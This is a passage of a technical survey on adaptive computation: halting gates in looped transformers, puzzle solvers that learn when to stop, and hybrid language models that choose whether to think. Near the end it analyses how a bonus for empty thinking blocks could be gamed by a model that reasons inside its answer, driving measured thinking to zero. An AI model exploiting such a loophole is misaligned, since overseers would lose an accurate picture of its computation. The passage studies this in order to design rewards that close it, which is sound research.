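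Mishra and colleagues first used a fixed weight ρ of 0.1, as Ouro had at the start of its training. The model then did all its work in the first loop, and the later loops passed the result on unchanged. When every loop gives the same prediction, the gate can satisfy the penalty by copying the prior, with no loss of accuracy. They attribute the result to applying the penalty before the model had learned much about language, and they avoided it by raising ρ gradually. This suggests a failure of training, although they raised ρ so cautiously that the final models did not fully match the prior.

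### Gates that collapse onto the first loop

Ouro's gate drifts towards the last loop when nothing restrains it, but a gate can also get stuck at the first. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) saw this early in the training of a similar model they built with 1.4 billion parameters. Once the gate exits after the first loop on every token, the later loops get no training signal and can't improve enough for the gate to assign them any probability. The model then trains as an ordinary language model without loops.

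They varied the penalty's weight and the learning-rate schedule. A warmup, which starts training with small updates and makes them larger over the first 1,000 steps, made the collapse less likely.

| Weight ρ | Without warmup | With warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Collapsed until the run ended at step 2,267 | Exit probability after loop 1 stayed near 0.9 for about 500 steps, recovered by about step 1,500 |
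| 0.15 | Collapsed, recovered within about 1,000 steps | No collapse |

A larger weight helps because a collapsed gate loses the entropy bonus. With four loops, always exiting at the first adds 0.07 to the loss at a weight of 0.05 and 0.21 at 0.15, which pushes probability back to the later loops. Mishra and colleagues found a weight of 0.1 too strong early on, but in their case the later loops did nothing, and the entropy bonus doesn't train loops to do more.

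The collapse did not show up in the text-prediction error while it was happening, because at that stage a model with one loop predicted text just as well. Marchenko and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the exit probabilities directly. When they applied reinforcement learning to the exit probabilities in a larger run, the gate again collapsed onto earlier loops.

They ran into a related problem when they converted an ordinary language model into a looped one with three loops. In one run, the gate stopped using the middle loop, whose prediction error then rose to about 10 nats. They fixed this by giving every loop a minimum weight in the prediction loss, whatever the gate's output. Splitting 5% of the weight equally among the three loops guaranteed each about 1.7%, which was enough to keep the middle loop's error low.

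In another of their runs, the penalty led to unnecessary computation. The run allowed eight loops with a penalty weight of 0.1, but loops five to eight changed the error by only about 0.01 or less. For changes that small, the formula for the best stopping distribution gives neighbouring loops probabilities within about 10% of each other. The gate did spread its probability evenly over loops four to eight, so it ran about six loops on average when four would have been enough.

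### Training the model and the stopping rule separately

In PonderNet and in Ouro's first stage, the stopping distribution determines both when the network stops and how much each step counts in training. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested whether using one distribution for both does harm. They trained small looped networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, using at most six loops. Some networks had a learned gate. Others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on each loop's error. These stopped once their leading answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up.

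The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy, over three seeds. The geometric weights and prior here use a halting probability of 0.3.

| Training | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform weights, confidence rule | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Gate with uniform prior | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Fixed geometric weights, confidence rule | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Gate with geometric prior | 2.80 | Not reached |

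The gates assigned harder expressions to later loops, so they had not collapsed. The problem was the predictions available at each loop. In a timing test with a geometric prior, one gated network reached only 76.1% accuracy even when it ran all six loops, while a network with fixed weights reached 100%. A larger gate did not fix this.

Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gate stopped early with little loss of accuracy on a network trained with fixed weights, but it did no better than the old gate on a network that had trained together with one. A gate can therefore learn a good stopping rule, but letting it control the training weights can damage the network.

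Their results on the released Ouro models were more mixed. They compared the gate with the best of several simple stopping rules on six benchmarks for each of the two models. The simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, including three in which it was also more accurate. These differences were often small and from single runs. Ouro's gate had the benefit of the second training stage, in which it could no longer affect the language model.

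### Puzzle solvers that learn to stop when they are right

Two small networks from 2025 learn when to halt from whether their current answer is correct, with no penalty for extra steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, by Guan Wang and colleagues, describes a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudokus, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. After each round, it estimates the value of halting, which is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the value of continuing, which is the best it can expect from halting later. It stops when halting has the higher estimated value.

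If the network's current answer has a 60% chance of being right and another round would raise that to 80%, the network should continue. Once the answer is right and will stay right, halting and continuing are both worth 1. The objective then gives no reason to stop, just as an option agent without a switching charge has no reason to prefer long options. Small errors in the network's estimates of these two values can determine when it stops. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that on Sudoku the network used far fewer rounds than the maximum with little loss of accuracy.

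Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the method in *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million parameters. She removed the estimate of the value of continuing because it required running the network a second time at each training step. The network estimates only whether its current answer is correct and stops when that seems more likely than not. In the example above, it would stop at 60% and miss the improvement to 80%. Accuracy on hard Sudokus was 87.4% with the simpler rule and 86.1% with the original one, so the missed improvements mattered little there.

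One reason is that both networks use early halting mainly to save time in training, by replacing solved puzzles with new ones. In evaluation, they run the full number of rounds, so a bad stopping rule can't cut an answer short. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, analysed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in August 2025 and found that repeated refinement of the answer contributed a great deal to the score, while adaptive halting changed it by only a few percentage points compared with a fixed 16 rounds.

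A gate trained on correctness can also collapse even when computation isn't penalized. *OccamNets* (2022) trains exit gates in an image classifier to stop wherever the prediction is already correct. A large enough network eventually gets every training image right, so the gate learns to stop on all inputs, including new ones that need more computation. *OccamNets* avoids this by no longer updating a gate's targets once accuracy at that exit passes a set level. The Tiny Recursive Model could develop the same fault if it came to solve all its training puzzles in the first round, but the fault would affect accuracy only if the model also halted early in use.

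## Language models that choose whether to think: one mode takes over, or thinking moves elsewhere

Many language models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They do their extra computation by producing text, whereas halting networks do it internally. An answer with 8,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly forty times as much computation as one with 200, which is a waste if the question is easy.

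A hybrid reasoning model can either think first or answer directly. In a set-up that several groups published in 2025, the model's first token selects the mode. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and gives the direct mode a small advantage, to teach the model to think only when thinking helps enough to outweigh that advantage.

A model may select the same mode for every question, a failure called mode collapse. It may also fail by selecting the direct mode and then reasoning at length in its answer, where a charge on the thinking mode does not apply.

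### When thinking is worth the charge

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of long and short answers to the same questions, so that it could produce both. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 maths problems. A correct answer earns 1 if the model answers directly and 1 − c if it thinks first, where the charge c is between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns −1 in either mode.

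If the model is right with probability d when it answers directly and t when it thinks, its expected rewards are 2d − 1 and (2 − c) · t − 1. Thinking is the better choice when

t > 2d / (2 − c)

With c = 0.2, thinking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by about a ninth relative to answering directly. A rise from 50% to 60% is enough, but a rise from 85% to 92% is not. If direct answers succeed more than 90% of the time, thinking can't increase the expected reward. If the model always fails, it gets −1 in both modes, so the reward doesn't encourage it to save computation on hopeless problems.

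### How one mode takes over

The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to each question (eight here), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Standard GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response. The mode token therefore has a weight of 1/201 when 200 tokens follow it and 1/8001 when 8,000 do. At these lengths, a direct answer affects the choice of mode about forty times as strongly as a long response.

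When Fang and colleagues trained their model this way, it came to choose the direct mode almost every time, for easy and hard questions alike. Within 120 updates, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses used in each update were long.

They blame the unequal weights, but the explanation needs another step, because a wrong direct answer also pushes forty times as hard, in the opposite direction. Let s be the probability of the direct mode and G the amount by which its average reward exceeds that of thinking. If length does not depend on whether an answer is right, the expected push towards the direct mode is proportional to

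s · (1 − s) · G · [(1 − s)/201 + s/8001]

The bracket is always positive, so the push has the same sign as G, and unequal weights change the speed of learning but not its direction. They also make a collapse onto the direct mode hard to undo, because the bracket is 28 times smaller at s = 0.99 than at s = 0.01.

The direction can change if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. In this example, c is 0.2, the model tries both modes equally often, and it is right 50% of the time when it answers directly and 90% when it thinks. The average reward is 0 for direct answers and 0.62 for thinking, so the group average is 0.31.

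| Response | Average advantage | Weight of mode token | Push towards its own mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, right, 200 tokens | +0.69 | 1/201 | +0.0034 |
| Direct, wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1.31 | 1/1001 | −0.0013 |
| Thinking, 8,000 tokens | +0.31 | 1/8001 | +0.00004 |

Half the direct answers are right, so the average push towards the direct mode is about +0.0011, far more than the push towards thinking. So training moves the model to the direct mode, even though thinking earns much more reward.

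The model's answers before reinforcement learning suggest that something like this happened. After the largest round of fine-tuning, its direct answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, averaged 441 tokens and were 82% correct. On AIME 2024, a much harder maths competition, they averaged 3,977 tokens and were 8% correct. Easy questions favour the direct mode, and because direct answers to them were about nine times shorter, each one moved the mode token about nine times as strongly as a direct answer to a competition problem.

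The collapse is a training failure and does not maximize the objective. On AIME, the same fine-tuned model was right 31% of the time when it thought, so thinking earned a higher reward than answering directly at any allowed value of c. Option-critic agents can also come to rely on a single option, but for them a charge on switching can make that optimal.

### A separate weight for the mode token

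To remedy this, *Thinkless* takes the mode token out of the average and gives it a fixed weight of 1/1000, whatever the response's length. This is about a fifth of the old weight for a 200-token answer and eight times the old weight for an 8,000-token answer.

With this change, the model at first chose thinking more often because thinking gave more correct answers. Its direct answers then improved, and it went back to answering the easier questions directly. The early move towards thinking also supports the analysis above. The reward was the same in both runs, so the old weights must have reversed the direction of learning, not just changed its speed.

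The weight still needs tuning. Fang and colleagues compared weights of 1/1000 and 0.5. The larger weight produced reliable direct answers earlier in training, but it also led the model to send questions to the thinking mode before it had learned to answer them directly. They warn that the choice of mode then only reflects how well the model did on each question at the start.

The table compares the original reasoning model with the trained hybrid. MATH-500 and Minerva Algebra are sets of maths problems harder than GSM8K but easier than AIME.

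| Test | Original: accuracy, tokens | Hybrid: accuracy, tokens | Questions on which the hybrid thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 | 84.2%, 624 | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 | 94.6%, 1,144 | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 | 81.8%, 2,555 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 | 27.3%, 7,099 | 100% |

The hybrid thinks more on harder tests, as intended. It loses 4.3 points on MATH-500 but still beats a router that picks a mode at random, which scored 76.1% while thinking on 48% of questions.

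On AIME, the hybrid thinks on every question yet uses 61% fewer tokens, so the saving comes from shorter thinking rather than mode choice. The reward doesn't penalize length within a mode, but GRPO still averages the loss for the rest of the response over its length, which reinforces each token of a correct answer more strongly when the answer is short. Shorter thinking probably also explains some of the savings elsewhere in the table.

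### A constraint that turns into a fixed bonus

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, begin with a constraint instead of a charge. Their model should answer directly as often as possible, provided that its overall accuracy does not fall below that of the original model. To train it, they turn the constraint into a penalty, as Harb and colleagues did with the limit on deliberation. The advantage of a response becomes

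A = δ · (1 if direct, 0 if not) + R − R_ref

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R_ref is the original model's average accuracy on the question, and δ is a bonus for answering directly. Training favours the direct mode when accuracy without thinking, plus δ, exceeds both accuracy with thinking and R_ref.

The designer sets δ by hand. Like a fixed deliberation cost, a fixed δ no longer guarantees the original limit. With δ = 0.05, the model should answer a question directly if its accuracy is 86% without thinking and 90% with it. If every question were like this, accuracy would fall by four percentage points.

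The bonus also applies to wrong answers, unlike the charge in *Thinkless*, so a model that cannot solve a problem in either mode gets a higher reward by giving up quickly.

The original model almost never answers without thinking first, so it would have almost no direct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore force half of the training responses into each mode and correct for the difference between this sampling and the model's own choices. This keeps both modes in the data even if the model comes to prefer one, which guards against collapse into a single mode. Updating every option at each step served a similar purpose for option agents.

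They report results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | +4.1 points | −50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | +1.4 points | −63.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% | +1.6 points | −44.7% |

Forcing the original model to answer everything directly used 80% fewer tokens but lowered average accuracy by 12.7 points, so choosing between the modes is better than dropping one. The cause of the small gains in accuracy is less clear, because the original model had not gone through the extra maths training, which may have improved answers in either mode.

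### Letting the two modes compete

*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) also samples both modes equally often, but it separates the reward for choosing a mode from the reward for answering well within it. For each question:

1. The model writes the same number of responses in each mode, and a scoring rule or reward model rates them.
2. A margin of 0.2 goes to the average score of the direct mode.
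3. Every response in the mode with the higher total gets a between-group reward of 1, and the others get 0. This reward affects only the mode token.
4. The best response within each mode gets a within-group reward of 1, which trains the whole response.

The method applies the between-group reward directly to the mode token, so the rest of a long response can no longer outweigh that token. It still needs two settings, the margin and the between-group reward's weight (1.0).

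The margin has less influence on maths questions than it seems to. The training run used four responses per question, two in each mode. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each mode's average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a margin of 0.2 only breaks ties in favour of the direct mode, as would any margin between 0 and 0.5. The exact size matters more for open-ended questions, where a reward model gives graded scores. In a test with several margins, larger ones made the model answer directly more often, so a designer can use the margin to adjust how much the model thinks.

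The paper measures how often the model picks the better mode, meaning the one that scores higher on average when the model tries both, or the shorter one if the scores are close. On MATH-500, this rate rose from 34.2% to 71.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 41.4% to 54.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Random choices would agree half the time, so the smaller model's choices are only slightly better than chance. The larger model's starting score is low because it thought on most questions, although the direct mode was usually preferable. If it had thought on all of them, always answering directly would have scored about 66%, not far below 71.9%. This comparison is rough because the preferred mode can change as the model improves.

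Reinforcement learning made the larger model think less on MATH-500 and the smaller one think more, which is reasonable if the smaller one needs to think to solve the same problems. The larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 56.7% to 66.7%.

### Reasoning after an empty thinking block

All three methods treat the mode token as a reliable sign of how much the model will think. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites evidence against this. Models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when a user tells them to skip to the answer, while models fine-tuned on examples usually comply. The survey also lists a measure called the trigger rate, the share of user queries on which a model starts a long chain of thought. If a model reasons in its answer instead, the trigger rate stays low even though the model still does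 the computation.

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model from Alibaba that lets the user select the mode. In no-think mode, the thinking block is empty and the model is supposed to answer straight away. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

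| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no-think | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |

On AIME, no-think mode still uses more than a third as many tokens as thinking mode. Its answers also contain words such as "wait" and "hmm", which are typical of a model checking its own reasoning. These words appeared 184 times in the no-think answers and 12,184 times in thinking mode, while the older model wrote none.

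Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because their example prompt asks the model to "reason step by step", so a model that shows its working is following instructions. Qwen3-8B is also newer and better than the model they compared it with, which could explain part of the difference in length.

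A cleaner comparison, between two models trained for the study on 80,000 examples each, shows that learning to think changed how a model behaved even in no-think mode. One model was trained only on direct answers, and the other on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On MATH-500, the direct-only model wrote 430 tokens on average and scored 53.1%. The mixed model in no-think mode wrote 2,971 tokens on average and scored 77.4%. Its answers contained 64,622 reflection words in total, while the direct-only model's contained none.

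Leakage depends heavily on the training details. Another mixed model trained on 80,000 examples wrote only 1,086 tokens. Training first on reasoning and then on the mixture, with 140,000 examples, reduced this to 586 tokens and cut the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 63%.

Wang and colleagues describe this recipe as preserving accuracy, but in their results on MMLU-STEM, a broad test of science and maths knowledge, no-think accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as the answers shrank from 2,014 to 957 tokens. The leaked reasoning had apparently been producing many of the correct answers.

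None of these models faced a charge on thinking. They learned by imitating examples, so the leakage shows that training failed to separate the modes, not that a model found a way to avoid a charge.

### Training in no-think mode brings the thinking back

Reinforcement learning can make the leakage much stronger. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in no-think mode, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems.

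The largest model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode, with answers of 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. The trained model moved part of the way towards these figures, though every answer still followed an empty thinking block.

The model's longer answers could have come from reusing its old thinking mode or from a newly learned way of solving problems that looks similar. Zhu and colleagues intervened in the network in three ways to test whether it was reusing the old mode.

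They first scaled up the changes that training had made to the network's weights. When these changes were tripled, the model wrote the marker that ends a thinking block in 51% of its answers, although no block was open. The original model had never done so in 1,260 no-think answers. The marker typically appeared 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in real thinking mode. At other multiples, accuracy rose to as much as 72%, compared with 74% in the original thinking mode.

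Next they looked at the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They identified eight directions per layer that separate thinking from no-think in the original model. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's values for the same text.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 0% |
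| Trained | 41.1% | 100% |
| Trained, with the original's values along the thinking directions | 24.4% | 25% kept |
| Original, with the trained model's values along those directions | 30.0% | 50% transferred |

For comparison, they replaced the eight directions along which the activations vary most in general. This removed 22% of the trained model's gain, compared with 75% for the thinking directions, and transferred 25% of the gain to the original model, compared with 50%. If the two answers to each of the 90 problems are treated as independent, the difference in removal is about 2.4 standard errors and the difference in transfer about 1.2. The evidence that the gain depends on the thinking directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are enough to improve the original model.

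Their last intervention traced how the network detects its current mode. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier tokens, and a few of them attend strongly to the empty thinking block. Blocking this attention in the 5% of heads where it was strongest moved the original model's activations 78% of the way towards thinking mode, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. The changes from training acted through some of the same heads, and one head accounted for 44% of the shift.

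This likely happened because correct answers resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded thinking. A single training step moved the activations towards thinking mode, while a step with the rewards shuffled within each group moved them slightly the other way.

### Would a charge on the thinking mode be gamed?

This experiment also had no charge on thinking, so the model gained nothing by keeping its reasoning outside the thinking block. The prompt had already closed the block, which left the answer as the only place to reason. This was not gaming, but the result shows that an empty thinking block can accompany nearly three times as much text as before.

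A bonus for the direct mode could turn the same tendency into gaming. *AdaptThink* adds a bonus, δ, when the model leaves the thinking block empty, so a model that reasons in its answer instead would collect δ and keep much of the benefit of thinking. The trained Qwen3-8B's accuracy, given above, was 43% in no-think mode and 74% with thinking, so δ would have to exceed 0.31 for no-think mode to give the higher reward. With exaggerated changes to its weights, the model reached 72% in no-think mode, and any δ above 0.02 would then be enough. The measured use of thinking would fall to zero, although the model would still be reasoning in its answers.

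The published results do not show thinking moving into the direct answers. *Thinkless* and *AdaptThink* both report the total length of responses, including the answer, and it fell by half or more on most tests. Some reasoning may still have moved, making the reduction smaller than it would otherwise have been. An experimenter could test this by training the same model with several values of δ, including zero, and comparing the length of its direct answers. If they grow longer as δ rises, the charge is causing the model to move its thinking there. If they grow just as much at δ = 0, the cause is the kind of leakage that Zhu and colleagues found.

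### How well mode switching works now

In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six hybrid models under the same conditions on five sets of maths, science and programming problems. They compared always thinking and never thinking with several ways of switching. In one, the model is prompted to judge the question's difficulty and decide how much to think. In another, the model acts as a router, classifying the question before answering it. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per response without extra training.

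| Model | Always think | Never think | Prompted choice | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8%, 26,600 | 18.7%, 14,000 | 13.2%, 29,200 | 14.0%, 24,700 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9%, 16,400 | 42.4%, 5,500 | 47.6%, 12,400 | 44.1%, 14,300 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4%, 19,700 | 24.5%, 800 | 32.9%, 4,000 | 29.2%, 9,100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5%, 13,500 | 27.0%, 915 | 46.3%, 8,200 | 39.2%, 7,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4%, 3,200 | 63.7%, 1,700 | 74.7%, 3,300 | 68.9%, 2,700 |
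| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9%, 8,900 | 72.3%, 2,400 | 80.8%, 7,400 | 77.8%, 7,400 |

Switching beats both always thinking and never thinking for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the two largest models. For the smallest model, never thinking is the most accurate and uses the least compute.

The "never think" column also suggests how much direct modes depend on leaked reasoning. In gpt-oss and Seed-OSS, turning thinking off cuts the text to less than a tenth of its usual length and lowers accuracy by 12 and 24 points. The other four models still write between about a quarter and just over half as much as when they think, and their accuracy drops by less than four points or improves. On AIME 2025, Qwen3.5-9B writes 12,800 tokens without thinking and 23,100 with it. The models differ in many other ways, but some direct modes may lose little accuracy because the model still reasons in its answer.

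Ning and colleagues also rebuilt *AdaptThink* for Qwen3.5-9B. It used 21% fewer tokens than always thinking, compared with 53% fewer in the original paper, though the model and most of the tests were different. Its accuracy was 45.0%. Choosing at random between the two fixed modes, with the same average length, would give about 41%, so the trained model seems to choose better than chance.

A router that they trained themselves saved far more tokens. Its responses averaged 5,000 tokens, with an accuracy of 44.6%. They were shorter than responses from the mode that is supposed to answer without thinking, probably because the router could also choose thinking with a limited budget.

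The reward in their training avoids the loophole of a bonus for the mode token, because it counts every token in the response:

R = 1 + 0.5 · max(0, 1 − T/T_ref) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

T is the length of the whole response and T_ref is the length when the model always thinks. Moving the reasoning from the thinking block into the answer leaves T unchanged, so it doesn't increase the bonus for a short response. Wrong answers don't get this bonus, which removes the incentive to give up at once.

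The reward still sets a rate at which accuracy trades against length. If T_ref is 20,000, a correct answer earns 1.125 with 15,000 tokens and 1.375 with 5,000. The shorter response therefore has the higher expected reward if its chance of being right is at least 82% of the longer one's, so the model should accept a fall in accuracy from 90% to 74%. When Ning and colleagues trained the prompted version with this reward, it maintained its average accuracy, but they found that it sometimes summarised its reasoning instead of working through it, and made mistakes on problems that needed four or more steps.
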